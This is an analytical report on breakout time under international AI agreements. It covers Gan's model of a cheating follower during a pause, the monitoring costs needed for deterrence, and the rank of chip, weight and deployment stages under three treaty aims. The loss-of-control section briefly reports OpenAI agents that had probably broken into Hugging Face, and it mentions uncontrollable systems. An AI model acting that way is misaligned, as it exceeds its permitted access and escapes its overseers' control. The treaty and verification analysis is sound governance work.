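A government that broke the deal late in Plan A's pause would need less time to break out than one that broke it early, because the number of legal chips keeps growing during the pause. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated how much less in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 preprint that uses Plan A as its example.

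In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower agree to stop improving their AI, but either could secretly continue. The endpoint for breakout time is the level at which the leader stopped, which suits an agreement meant to keep rivals from racing. A cheating follower's breakout time is therefore its catch-up time, the time it needs to reach that level.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

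The follower advances through its own research and by borrowing from the leader, for example by using the leader's algorithms or training on the answers of its models. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. Borrowing closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left, so it slows down as the follower runs out of things to copy. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after T* months:

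T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

δ is the share of the remaining gap that borrowing closes each month. To get u, divide the follower's monthly progress from borrowing by its progress from its own research, both at the moment the leader halts.

Nobody has measured δ or u. Gan infers them from two judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*: China is about four to eight months behind the United States, and it would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a lag of six months, catch-up takes twice as long as the lag, and the ratio between them depends only on u:

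catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio equals 2 when u is about 3.9. A follower then gains 3.9 times as much from borrowing as from its own research, so about 80% of its progress is borrowed. Putting this u into the first formula gives δ = ln(4.9) / 12 = 0.132, or about 13% of the remaining gap each month.

| Months since the leader halted | Gap left | Closed in the last three months |
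|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | |
| 3 | 59% | 41% |
| 6 | 31% | 28% |
| 9 | 13% | 19% |
| 12 | 0% | 13% |

At its initial speed, the follower would have caught up in six months. It needs twelve because it borrows less over time and has only its own slow research to rely on near the end. The result is sensitive to the lag. If catch-up still takes a year, a four-month lag implies that the follower borrows 94% of its progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58%.

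These formulas assume that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) used a fuller model of AI development, and the later preprint adds a follower to it. The model's capability scale runs from an AI that can automate software engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes a country at full speed 18 months. Compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so compute growth alone doubles the speed every 12 months. Better models also speed up research. When the model is fitted to the same lag and catch-up time, the follower at first gets 81% of its progress by borrowing, and borrowing closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

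A leader that pauses alone can wait at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Two countries that pause together can wait longer. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI, is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 7% if both pause for 24 months, with safety research continuing during the pauses. These figures assume that the danger ends when one country reaches the top of the scale. If the other country also continues to the top, the chance is 79% with the 24-month joint pause and 99% with a race.

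Slowing only the leader can increase the risk. The AI Futures Project favours a monthly cap on the risk each company may take, partly because it would slow companies most in the late, dangerous stage. In Gan's simulation, such a cap lowers the risk from the leader's own AI, but a racing follower then nearly catches up just when AI is most dangerous. The global risk rises from 80% to 97%, and the catch-up time falls to 1.5 months at one point.

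### Why the time shrinks while the gap stays the same

If the follower cheats during a joint pause, the leader keeps its lead only if

detection time + response time < catch-up time

This is the condition for a positive margin. (If the pause is due to end before the leader would have responded, the leader restarts on schedule, and the time left in the pause replaces the left-hand side.)

During the pause neither country improves its models, so the gap between them stays the same. But their chip stocks keep growing, so a follower that starts to cheat later can do its own research faster. In the simple formula, after a year the follower's research speed has doubled, u has fallen from 3.9 to 1.95, and catch-up takes ln(2.95) / 0.132 = 8.2 months. After two years it takes 5.1 months. The full model gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

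An inspector who compared the two countries' best models every month would not notice any of this. A time limit for detection set at the start can therefore become too long, even if inspectors always meet it. Suppose the parties design their inspections to detect a violation within a year, which is just about enough on the first day. If the follower starts to cheat in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the limit, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before they found out.

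Detection and response both have to fit into this shrinking period. If the leader needs three months to restart its programme, inspectors have nine months to detect a violation that begins on the first day. They have less than six months if it begins after a year, and less than three if it begins after two years.

The catch-up time shrinks only because the follower's compute grows. If that compute stayed constant, Gan's equation would give about 15 months at any date. Gan assumes that the secret programme runs at the follower's normal full speed and benefits from all the growth. This assumption fits a government that misuses its declared data centres. A project at hidden sites would benefit much less if inspectors kept track of every new chip, and its catch-up time would then shrink mainly through better algorithms.

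### What it takes to deter a secret advance

Gan next asks whether two governments would pay for enough inspection to sustain such an agreement. The model assigns each government a payoff for every outcome.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

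The payoffs combine the value of surviving (1), the value of strategic control over AI (4), the chance of catastrophe and a deduction for developing AI (0.8) or pausing (0.2). The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race, while a successful cheater takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Two countries that pause therefore get 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 each.

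Without inspections, each government does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and get a payoff of 1.0. With inspections, a cheater risks discovery. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its programme, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

Monitoring has to be intensive enough that countries don't gain from cheating on average, and it has to be more intensive when inspectors have less time. It also has to be cheap enough that each country still does better with the agreement than in a race, since otherwise it would have no reason to sign.

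In symbols, m is the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of discoveries a month while someone is cheating. The window w is the catch-up time minus the response time, and so the longest detection time that still allows a timely response. Inspectors discover a secret advance within the window with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The agreement can hold only if

ξ / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R) / η

where ξ = ln[(B − R) / (C − R)]

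B, C and R are the payoffs for an unanswered breakout, a joint pause and a race, and η is what each country pays per unit of monitoring. The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with complying.

With Gan's numbers, ξ is ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. Monitoring costs 27 per unit of intensity, so neither country would accept an intensity above 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556. At the start, when the window is 12 months, deterrence needs an intensity of only 0.383 / 12 = 0.0319, so the agreement can hold. The required intensity rises as the window shrinks and reaches 0.0556 at 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, the shortest window for which the agreement can hold.

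At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would need 31 months on average to discover a secret advance that takes 12 months to succeed. They would discover it in time in 32% of cases, and in the other 68% the follower would catch up first. The threat of discovery would still deter cheating, because a cheater can expect 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5, the same as it gets by complying.

A government that cares about its security as well as the other side's incentives would want far more. But even if both countries spent their whole gain from the agreement on monitoring, a secret advance at the start would still succeed about half the time. The AI Futures Project gives its hidden Chinese project less than a 10% chance of success. For a secret advance on the first day to have a 10% chance in Gan's model, monitoring would have to cost less than 8 per unit instead of 27. For one after two years,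 it would have to cost less than 4.

### How long the agreement holds

Monitoring has to become more intensive as the window shrinks. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement before subtracting the cost of inspections, so the agreement is no longer worthwhile once the necessary monitoring costs more than that.

| Month of the pause | Window | Cost of the monitoring needed to deter | Can the agreement hold? |
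|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | no |

The window falls below the minimum of 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but neither government would pay them enough to do it. The date depends heavily on the price of monitoring and the time needed to respond. This table shows the last month in which the agreement can hold during a planned 36-month pause.

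| Cost of monitoring | Immediate response | Response takes 1 month | Response takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (13.5) | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline (27) | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double (54) | never | never | never |

At the baseline cost, two months of hesitation shorten the agreement by eight months. A government that spends weeks deciding whether a finding is serious, as the members of a consensus council might, loses much of the benefit of inspections. The calculation stops at month 31.8 because the rest of the planned pause is then as short as the catch-up time, so a leader that did nothing would restart before the follower caught up. Faster compute growth also shortens the agreement. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement can hold only until month 10.9.

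Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Gan's dates suggest that a pause that long, with growing compute, would need terms that change over time. Gan mentions a detection standard that tightens each year and an earlier scheduled restart. The dates don't apply directly to Plan A, because the model stops both countries near the start of its scale, when AI can automate software engineering, while Plan A would stop them near the top.

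The parties could also make the agreement more valuable. In the baseline simulation, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If inspectors also made sure that the follower matched the leader's safety research, the risk left after a 36-month joint pause would fall by about a third. When Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the bargaining step, the value of a joint pause rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, each side will accept higher monitoring costs, and the agreement can hold until month 25.5. Inspecting the safety work would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer unless it raised that cost by more than 27%.

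### Rivals that are nearly equal

The 12-month window applies to a follower that copies most of its progress. Gan recalculates it for followers that do more of their own research, keeping the six-month lag. The second column gives the share of the leader's compute that the follower would need to reach its research speed, assuming that speed rises with the square root of compute.

| Share of progress borrowed | Own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time at the start | Last month the agreement can hold |
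|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 1.7% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | about 7% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | about 18% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0% | 50% | 6.0 months | never |
| 0% | 100% | 4.4 months | never |

A share of 1.7% seems low for China. The figure follows from the AI Futures Project's two judgments and Gan's assumptions about how compute speeds up research, so an error in any of them would change it. If China's unaided research is worth even 7% of the leader's compute, the agreement lasts eight months instead of nineteen.

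Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline price neither country would pay for that, so no agreement could start. At half the price an agreement could start, because the window then has to be only 3.45 months. Cheaper inspections extend an agreement between unequal rivals and can make one possible between near equals.

If the two countries are equally capable when they pause, a cheater is ahead from the first day and the catch-up time is zero. Gan therefore assumes that a breakout succeeds only once the cheater has built a decisive lead. The size of that lead is Δ, the distance a country at full speed covers in the first Δ months of the scale. If the violation begins in month d of the pause, the violator needs

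12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)]

months to build it. For Δ = 12 this gives 12 months at the start and 12 × log₂(1.25) = 3.86 months after two years.

| Decisive lead | Window at the start | After 24 months | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | never |
| 9 months | 9.0 months | 2.7 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 3.9 months | 12.4 |
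| 18 months (the whole scale) | 18.0 months | 6.5 months | 22.8 |

In the model, an agreement between equals depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive, which nobody knows. At the baseline price, no agreement would be worth signing for a government that believed even a six-month lead was decisive.

Many pauses would end up in the case where the leader and follower are equal. Gan assumes that a complying follower stops both borrowing and researching, which keeps the gap open. But if an agreement only barred progress beyond the leader's level, the follower could catch up without violating it, after about a year at its normal speed.

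How long the agreement can hold also depends on how much control both sides expect the leader to have after a race. If they expect 55%, the follower gains less from pausing and the agreement can hold only until month 10.8. If they expect 60%, it can hold only until month 2.9.

### Slowing the follower's research or its borrowing

Governments can also lengthen the window by slowing the follower. Limits on chip sales mainly slow its own research, while better security around algorithms and models mainly slows its borrowing. In the simple formula, with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, slowing either the research or the borrowing by 10% adds about 0.6 months.

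Gan tests larger cuts in the full model. At the start of the pause, halving the rate of borrowing adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3, and cutting its research speed by a quarter adds 1.5. If the rate of borrowing were halved, a leader that pauses alone could wait 15.2 months instead of 12, and the simulated risk of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 18%. The model leaves out what these measures would cost and whether governments could carry them out.

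Better security looks more than twice as useful as limits on chip growth, but only early in the pause. Halving chip growth has little effect on the first day, but its effect grows every month. The first row of the next table is Gan's, and the other two come from solving the same equation for later dates.

| Violation begins in | No measure | Growth of research capacity halved | Borrowing halved |
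|---|---|---|---|
| month 0 | 12.0 months | 13.3 months | 14.9 months |
| month 12 | 8.6 months | 11.3 months | 10.2 months |
| month 24 | 5.7 months | 9.4 months | 6.5 months |

By the end of the first year, slower growth lengthens the window more than less borrowing does. By the end of the second, slower growth adds 3.7 months and less borrowing adds 0.8, and only the limit on growth keeps the window above the 6.89 months the agreement needs. A government planning a pause of a few months should first protect its algorithms and models, but for a pause of several years it would have to slow the growth of the other side's usable compute. Plan A does the opposite with legal chips.

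### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on values that Gan chose. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk of a full-speed takeoff from the AI Futures Project, which wrote its proposals in about a week. It offers both figures only "for the sake of example". Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control in the payoffs, and that the cost of monitoring is also illustrative.

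How long the agreement can hold depends strongly on the value of control. If control is worth 6 instead of 4, the shortest workable window rises to 8.6 months and the agreement can hold only until about month 12. If control is worth 2, cheating is worth exactly as much as complying, so the agreement needs no monitoring to deter it. Other assumptions matter much less. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the last date the agreement can hold moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

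The risks in the bargaining step are also much lower than those in Gan's own simulations, where the chance of catastrophe is 2.3% with a 36-month joint pause and 80% with a race from the start. If governments believed those figures, a leader that discovered a violation would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in disaster. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the leader's threat to race to work, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat works from the first day, but there is so little to gain from pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

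Gan assumes that the window for a secret advance by the leader stays at 12 months throughout the pause. But the leader's stock of chips grows in that time, as the follower's does. If the leader's window shrinks in the same way, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the leader becomes the harder country to deter and the last date moves up from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a country caught in time ends up no better off than in an ordinary race. A cheater caught after eight months would probably keep some of its advantage, which would make cheating more attractive. However, Gan notes that governments that expect to renew an agreement repeatedly have more reason to keep it.

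Gan, the preprint's only author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, as in the companion preprint on risk ceilings. He says he checked all the output. Readers can recompute the payoffs, the 6.89 months and the shrinking catch-up times from the published formulas, but they can't check whether those formulas describe real countries.

In this model, a follower that cheats may gain only a temporary lead. Gan calculates what happens if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does not respond for the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen level after 12 months, but it then has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. When the leader restarts on schedule, it overtakes the follower and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Gan says the breakout would then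 not be decisive if winning meant finishing first. The time to respond matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government can use it before anyone reaches the top.

The leader wins in that calculation because its compute has grown 64-fold during the pause, so progress that would have taken 18 months before the pause now takes it under four. This growth in compute is the "dry tinder" that Davidson objects to in Plan A.

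## Ranking the stages of AI development under three treaty aims

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that cheats has a breakout time of 12 months, while the AI Futures Project's estimates imply 26 years for a hidden project. The figures differ mainly because they start from different assumptions. The table shows what each case holds fixed.

| Case | Endpoint | Count starts when | Violator's resources | Breakout time |
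|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal | 25 kg of U-235 at weapons grade | declared plants begin to enrich for a bomb | 5,060 IR-1s and 300 kg of UF6 | 11.6 months |
| *AI breakout time* | full recursive self-improvement or help with biological attacks | a team sets out from the best permitted model | ample, within a cap on chips | target of 2 to 3 years |
| MIRI's draft, extended to larger runs | a training run of 10^26 FLOP | the run begins | 10,000 hidden chips | 386 days |
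| AI Futures Project's Plan A | superintelligence | the deal begins | 500,000 hidden chips | 26 years |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | the level at which the leader stopped | the follower starts to cheat | a national programme at full speed | 12 months at first, 5.7 after two years |

Gan's endpoint is much closer than superintelligence, and his violator has a whole national programme instead of a hidden one. Proposals also differ widely over how much computation is dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which cap the size of a training run. MIRI's cap is 10^24 FLOP, another is 10^25, and two are 10^27. If each cap were the endpoint, 10,000 hidden chips would reach the lowest in four days and the highest in almost 11 years.

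Negotiators could trade limits on Iran's centrifuges against limits on its uranium because the endpoint and the violator stayed the same whichever limit they changed. Each ranking of the stages of AI development must likewise use one endpoint and one violator.

### Conversion time and added time

One way to rank the stages is by conversion time, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. This is the time a violator would need to reach the endpoint if it already had the item at a given stage, such as a chip factory, a stock of chips or a file of weights.

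The other way to rank the stages is by added time, the number of months that a limit at a stage adds to breakout time while the other limits stay in place. Negotiators need this figure to decide which limits are worth a concession.

An example with invented numbers shows that the two orders can differ. A dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train. A state has 100,000 H100s, and inspectors account for all but 10,000 of them. A factory on its territory can make 500 H100s a month. The best permitted model has already had a tenth of the necessary training, so anyone who stole it would have to do only the other nine tenths. With every limit in place, the state has to do all the training on its 10,000 hidden chips, which takes 12.7 months by the chips-to-days formula from the section on MIRI's draft.

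| Stage | Conversion time | Limit | Breakout time without that limit | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | less than a week, from the finished dangerous model | guarding the best permitted model | 11.4 months | 1.3 months |
| Chip stock | 1.3 months, from 100,000 installed chips | the chip register | 1.3 months | 11.4 months |
| Chip manufacture | 22.5 months, from the factory alone | inspectors at the factory | 10.1 months | 2.6 months |

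Weights rank first by conversion time and last by added time. The dangerous weights don't exist until the violation is almost complete, so until then inspectors can guard only the permitted model, which accounts for a tenth of the work of producing the dangerous one. The chip register adds the most time because it denies the violator nine tenths of the state's computing power.

Inspecting the factory adds more breakout time the longer the agreement lasts. If the agreement left the factory uninspected for three years, the state could legally set aside another 18,000 chips, and a breakout would take 4.4 months instead of 12.7. Inspecting it from the start would add more than eight months by the end of the third year.

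The ranking also depends on which models exist. If a company had already built the dangerous model and kept it in a vault, the state could steal it within a week. Until someone secured the vault, limits on chips or factories would not lengthen the breakout time.

Warning alone can't protect a stage with a very short conversion time. If the other parties need a month to respond and a thief needs a week to put a stolen model to use, the margin is negative even when inspectors learn of the theft within an hour. At that stage the agreement has to rely on security that prevents the theft.

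Theft of weights is also unusually hard to notice. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a count finds nothing missing, whereas inspectors' counts come up short when a state diverts uranium. Chip factories are at the other extreme, because ASML's machines are so expensive that, as *AI breakout time* points out, each sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 purchase.

### Where detection fails first

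Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in the eight proposals by which of three problems they address: keeping monitored chips from being used in a violation, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are undeclared. The proposals cover the first problem in more depth than the other two.

The paper then considers how each problem changes as better algorithms reduce the computation that a violation requires. According to the paper, monitoring of declared chips should still work, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Tracking new chips should also still work, because so few companies can make them. ASML has a monopoly on lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth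 memory for those chips.

Finding undeclared chips is where they expect enforcement to fail first, since a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | cooling towers or large chillers on a building of only about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
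| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | none, since the site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a small building stands out. A classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four of these. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold of 10,000 chips rests largely on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that deliberately hides its sites might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

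Electricity records have a similar limit. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check each one. Above 0.1 megawatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

Inspectors could also work from sales records. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million might remain unaccounted for after a closer search. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project believes the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

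Smuggling despite US export controls is a reason for caution about such figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. By the formula, that many chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days. The smugglers evaded American regulators, but the Chinese government may well know where many of the chips are. An agreement would still depend on China declaring chips that it obtained in violation of US export controls.

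Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme covers hardware, so it has no category for the theft or publication of weights. Only two of the eight proposals track where AI researchers work, which is one of the few checks available for research and algorithms. The scheme also covers detection but not the response, so it can't give a margin.

Two of the proposals set limits that give a breakout time for declared chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten don't calculate it. Both cap the size of a training run at 10^27 FLOP and also cap the speed of any one cluster. The stricter speed cap is 10^19 FLOP a second, or about 10,000 H100s. A company that used the largest legal cluster to break the size cap would need 10.6 years to reach 10^27 FLOP at the 30% efficiency the formula assumes. The other proposal allows ten times the speed, which cuts the time to 386 days. Linking several clusters would shorten both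 times, so inspectors would also have to check the connections between sites.

### Misuse

Someone who wants to cause mass harm doesn't need to train a model if they can get a copy of a dangerous one and enough chips to run it. *Part III* of a series on secure AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed device that pairs an AI chip with a tamper-resistant processor, which checks what the chip does and can prove it to outsiders. A violator would have to break into a large number of these devices to carry out an illegal training run, but a few might be enough to break rules on deployment or further training, and one might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

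Random inspection is much more likely to catch large sabotage schemes than small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest that testers take apart or probe about one in a thousand finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 sabotaged devices into production, the testers would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. If it needed only one sabotaged device, the chance would be 0.1%.

Limits on what chips may compute are also less effective against misuse than against illegal training. Aarne and Petrie note that the harm from misuse often depends on what a person does with a computation's result, which a processor attached to the chip can't detect.

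Public weights cap breakout time for misuse, because a violator who can neither steal nor train a dangerous model can wait until someone publishes one that is just as capable. *AI breakout time* put open-weight models six to eight months behind the best closed ones, and Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in May 2026. With a four-month lag, if a company finished a dangerous model in January, anyone could download an equally capable one in May. Perfect security around the original or the strictest limit on chips would then delay misuse by only about four months, far short of the two to three years called for in the LessWrong post.

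The ceiling would rise if an agreement stopped companies from publishing weights above a certain level. For preventing misuse, that rule might add more time than any limit on hardware. It would have to apply everywhere, though, since a single publisher outside the agreement would bring the ceiling back down. A lag measured on general tests may also be a poor guide to the lag in a single skill. Open models could trail by four months overall but by more or less in biology.

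### Loss of control

Breakout time is measured from the start of a violation, but a company could lose control of an AI system without violating anything. If an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, for example, a company's new method might produce an uncontrollable system at 10^25. The company may not know that the system is uncontrollable, and inspectors would have no violation to measure breakout time from.

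An agreement could instead start the count at the last test that showed a system to be safely below the endpoint. Testing would then have to be frequent enough to leave time for a response. If a developer could get from the permitted level to the endpoint in six months, and shutting down its work took one month, inspectors would have to test at least every five months, and more often if AI sped up the research. The tests would also have to be able to reveal the danger. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage and that many important properties may remain impossible to verify.

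Two incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of detection time when the developer isn't trying to hide anything. OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Detection took about two months in the case of Australia's Medicare portal. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 39 days on 100,000 chips, so detection after a week would leave most of the run remaining, but detection after two months would come too late to interrupt it.

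For this aim, declared data centres are the most useful place to inspect. A company that crosses the line by accident will probably do so on chips that inspectors already know about, and it has good reason to cooperate once it learns of the danger. Inspectors can cut a facility's power from one point, so the response could take minutes if everyone agrees it is necessary. The difficulty is recognising the danger in time, which would require inspectors to monitor the use of finished models as well as training.

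Limits on chips also help by slowing every developer, whatever its intentions. The AI Futures Project expects a tenfold cut in research computing to slow development sixfold. A final phase of one month would then last six months, giving the developer and the inspectors more time to notice that something is wrong. This benefit doesn't depend on knowing when the count began.

### Racing

When the endpoint is a lead over a rival, the outcome depends on how fast each side can move compared with the other. That speed depends largely on the stock of chips, and a state can use its whole declared stock by openly leaving the agreement. Growth in the stock also matters, especially over a pause of several years, as in Gan's model.

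An agreement can deal with this danger in two ways. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, the secure processors prove that each side is following the rules, but nothing stops a government from breaking them. Other governments would respond by leaving the agreement too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processors block prohibited computations, and changing the rules requires the consent of all or most parties.

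Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to ask when such agreements would hold. A state does better by keeping the agreement as long as

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

W is the value of winning the race, where keeping the agreement is worth 1. p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and q is the chance that the state that defects first wins the race. The table gives the highest q at which the agreement still holds.

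| Value of winning (W) | 10% risk of catastrophe | 33% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | any | any |
| 2 | 56% | 75% | any |
| 3 | 37% | 50% | 67% |

Fast detection keeps q near 50%, because the other side rejoins the race almost at once. Aarne and Petrie consider W = 1.5 and a 10% risk reasonable, and at those values a state would have to believe that it had about a three-in-four chance of winning before it defected. If winning is worth three times as much as the agreement and the risk is 10%, even instant detection isn't enough. Where the risk is greater than 1 − 1/W, the agreement holds however large the defector's advantage. (The paper prints this cut-off as 1/W, which agrees with its own inequality only when W is 2.)

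In the model, losing the race is no better than a catastrophe, which makes defection look less attractive than it is. A state that put the value of losing at 0.3 would defect once its chance of winning passed 68% instead of 74%. The same inequality applies to a leading state's decision to sign. With an 80% chance of winning and W = 1.5, the state would prefer the race unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker state could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leading state.

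Their argument about verification follows from q. If breaking the rules briefly but on a large scale could give a state a decisive advantage, q would be close to 100% however quickly the others found out. At W = 1.5 and a 10% risk, defecting would then be worth 1.35, compared with 1 for complying, and an agreement that relied only on verification would become unstable. They doubt that this is a realistic danger at present because, with monitoring in near real time, the violator would have to finish within perhaps hours.

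That allowance of hours depends on an equally fast response. If the other government needed three months to decide and restart its programme, a violation would succeed if it became decisive within that time. Verification shortens detection time but not breakout time, so it can't produce a positive margin when breakout time is shorter than response time. Verification alone would fail, for example, against an open breakout under Plan A, which might take only 26 days once the chip stock had grown tenfold. Davidson calls the underlying problem "dry tinder", and Aarne and Petrie call it a "compute overhang".

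Rules built into the chips would lengthen breakout time, because a government would first have to bypass them or make new chips without them. However, a violator could find a software flaw that affects a great many chips at once. It could then race ahead while its rivals' chips were still bound by the rules, and if new rules required its consent, it could also block any change. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie judge that verification-based agreements would probably be more stable overall, provided that nobody can win quickly.

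The two approaches can also be combined. A government might claim to have lost chips that it had moved to a hidden site. If every chip needed a regularly renewed licence to operate, the other parties could refuse to renew the licences of the missing ones. The hidden chips would then stop working without anyone having to find them, unless the violator could break the processor that enforced the licences. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of such a processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

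### The stages compared

The next table gives conversion times for each stage under each aim. For misuse, the violator has 100,000 chips wherever it needs them, as in the worked example. For loss of control, the violator is a leading AI company, and for racing, it is a state with a national programme. Figures marked "judgement" have no supporting source or calculation.

| Stage, and what the violator holds | Misuse | Loss of control | Racing |
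|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture: a working factory, but no chips | about 2 years (worked example) | years (judgement) | years (judgement) |
| Chip stock: chips in storage | 5 months (4 to build a data centre, then the formula) | 1 to 2 years, plus construction (guess in *AI breakout time*) | 6 to 12 months, plus construction (*Agreements Have a Clock*) |
| Data centre: installed chips | 6 weeks (formula) | 1 to 2 years (same guess) | 6 to 12 months (*Agreements Have a Clock*) |
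| Research and algorithms: a better method | no route without chips; halving the computation halves the run (formula) | years could become months (judgement) | a few months' difference (Gan's figures for borrowing) |
| Training run: a run half finished | 3 weeks (formula) | weeks, if the run is the dangerous one (judgement) | weeks to months (judgement) |
| Weights: a finished model | days, from a dangerous model (judgement) | months to 2 years, from the best permitted model (judgement) | days to draw level, months to take the lead (judgement) |
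| Deployment: access to a running model | hours, for a user who gets round the safeguards (judgement) | unknown, since the count may have no start | no lead; copying from its answers leaves a follower one or two generations behind (*AI breakout time*) |

The physical stages rank in the same order under all three aims. A factory takes longest to turn into a dangerous model, followed by stored chips, installed chips and an unfinished training run, because each is a later step on the same route. Inspectors could therefore use the same priorities for these stages whatever the agreement's aim, checking running data centres far more often than stored chips.

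This order does not hold for weights and deployment, whose rank depends on the treaty's aim. If the aim is to prevent misuse, they are the most urgent stages, because someone with access to a dangerous model has almost reached the endpoint. If the aim is to prevent a race between states, stolen weights only bring a state level with its rival, and using the rival's public model gives it no lead. If the aim is to prevent loss of control, breakout time from the best permitted model depends on how much research that model can do by itself. Research has no fixed rank under any aim, because a new method is useless without chips but shortens breakout time on every route that uses them.

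Public weights also change the misuse column. As long as companies keep publishing them, a violator can wait four to eight months for an equally capable model, so nobody would choose the two-year route through a chip factory. Chip routes still matter for the other two aims, where the endpoint is beyond any model that could be published under the agreement.

The limit that adds the most breakout time depends on the treaty's aim. Preventing the theft and publication of dangerous weights probably adds the most time against misuse, and limits on the stock and growth of chips add the most against racing. Against loss of control, the strongest candidates are limits on what declared data centres may run, combined with fewer chips for research. Only the figure for chips comes from a calculation, and its inputs were invented. Chip limits are still the safest choice for governments that can't agree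 on an aim, since they lengthen the breakout time for two of the three aims and slow an illegal training run. But they would do little to prevent misuse where a dangerous model already exists.

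## Whether AI breakout time can be estimated

The inputs to Iran's one-year breakout estimate were well known, but experts still disagreed about the result by several months. AI breakout has no agreed endpoint, and the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year. AI may also speed up AI research.

### Endpoints that nobody can measure

No amount of computation, data or chips marks the point at which an AI system becomes dangerous. The IAEA's quantity of uranium is also disputed, but using Cochran's smaller figure only halves Iran's breakout time, whereas the caps on training runs in the AI proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

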